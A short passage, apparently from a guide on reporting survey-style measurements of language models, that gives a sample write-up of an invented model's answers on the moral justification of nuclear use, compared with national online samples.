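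A researcher can report most of this in a few sentences. For the invented model, if the researcher had used 40 wordings five times each and had no refusals, the main result could read: "Asked in English whether nuclear use can be morally justified, the model strongly disagreed in 45 percent of 200 runs (40 wordings, five runs each, margin of error about 9 points). In online quota samples from June 2023, the figure was 57 percent for Japanese, 44 for Britons, 38 for Americans and 25 for Indians. The model was less averse than the Japanese and more averse than Indians, and we could not distinguish it from Britons or Americans."
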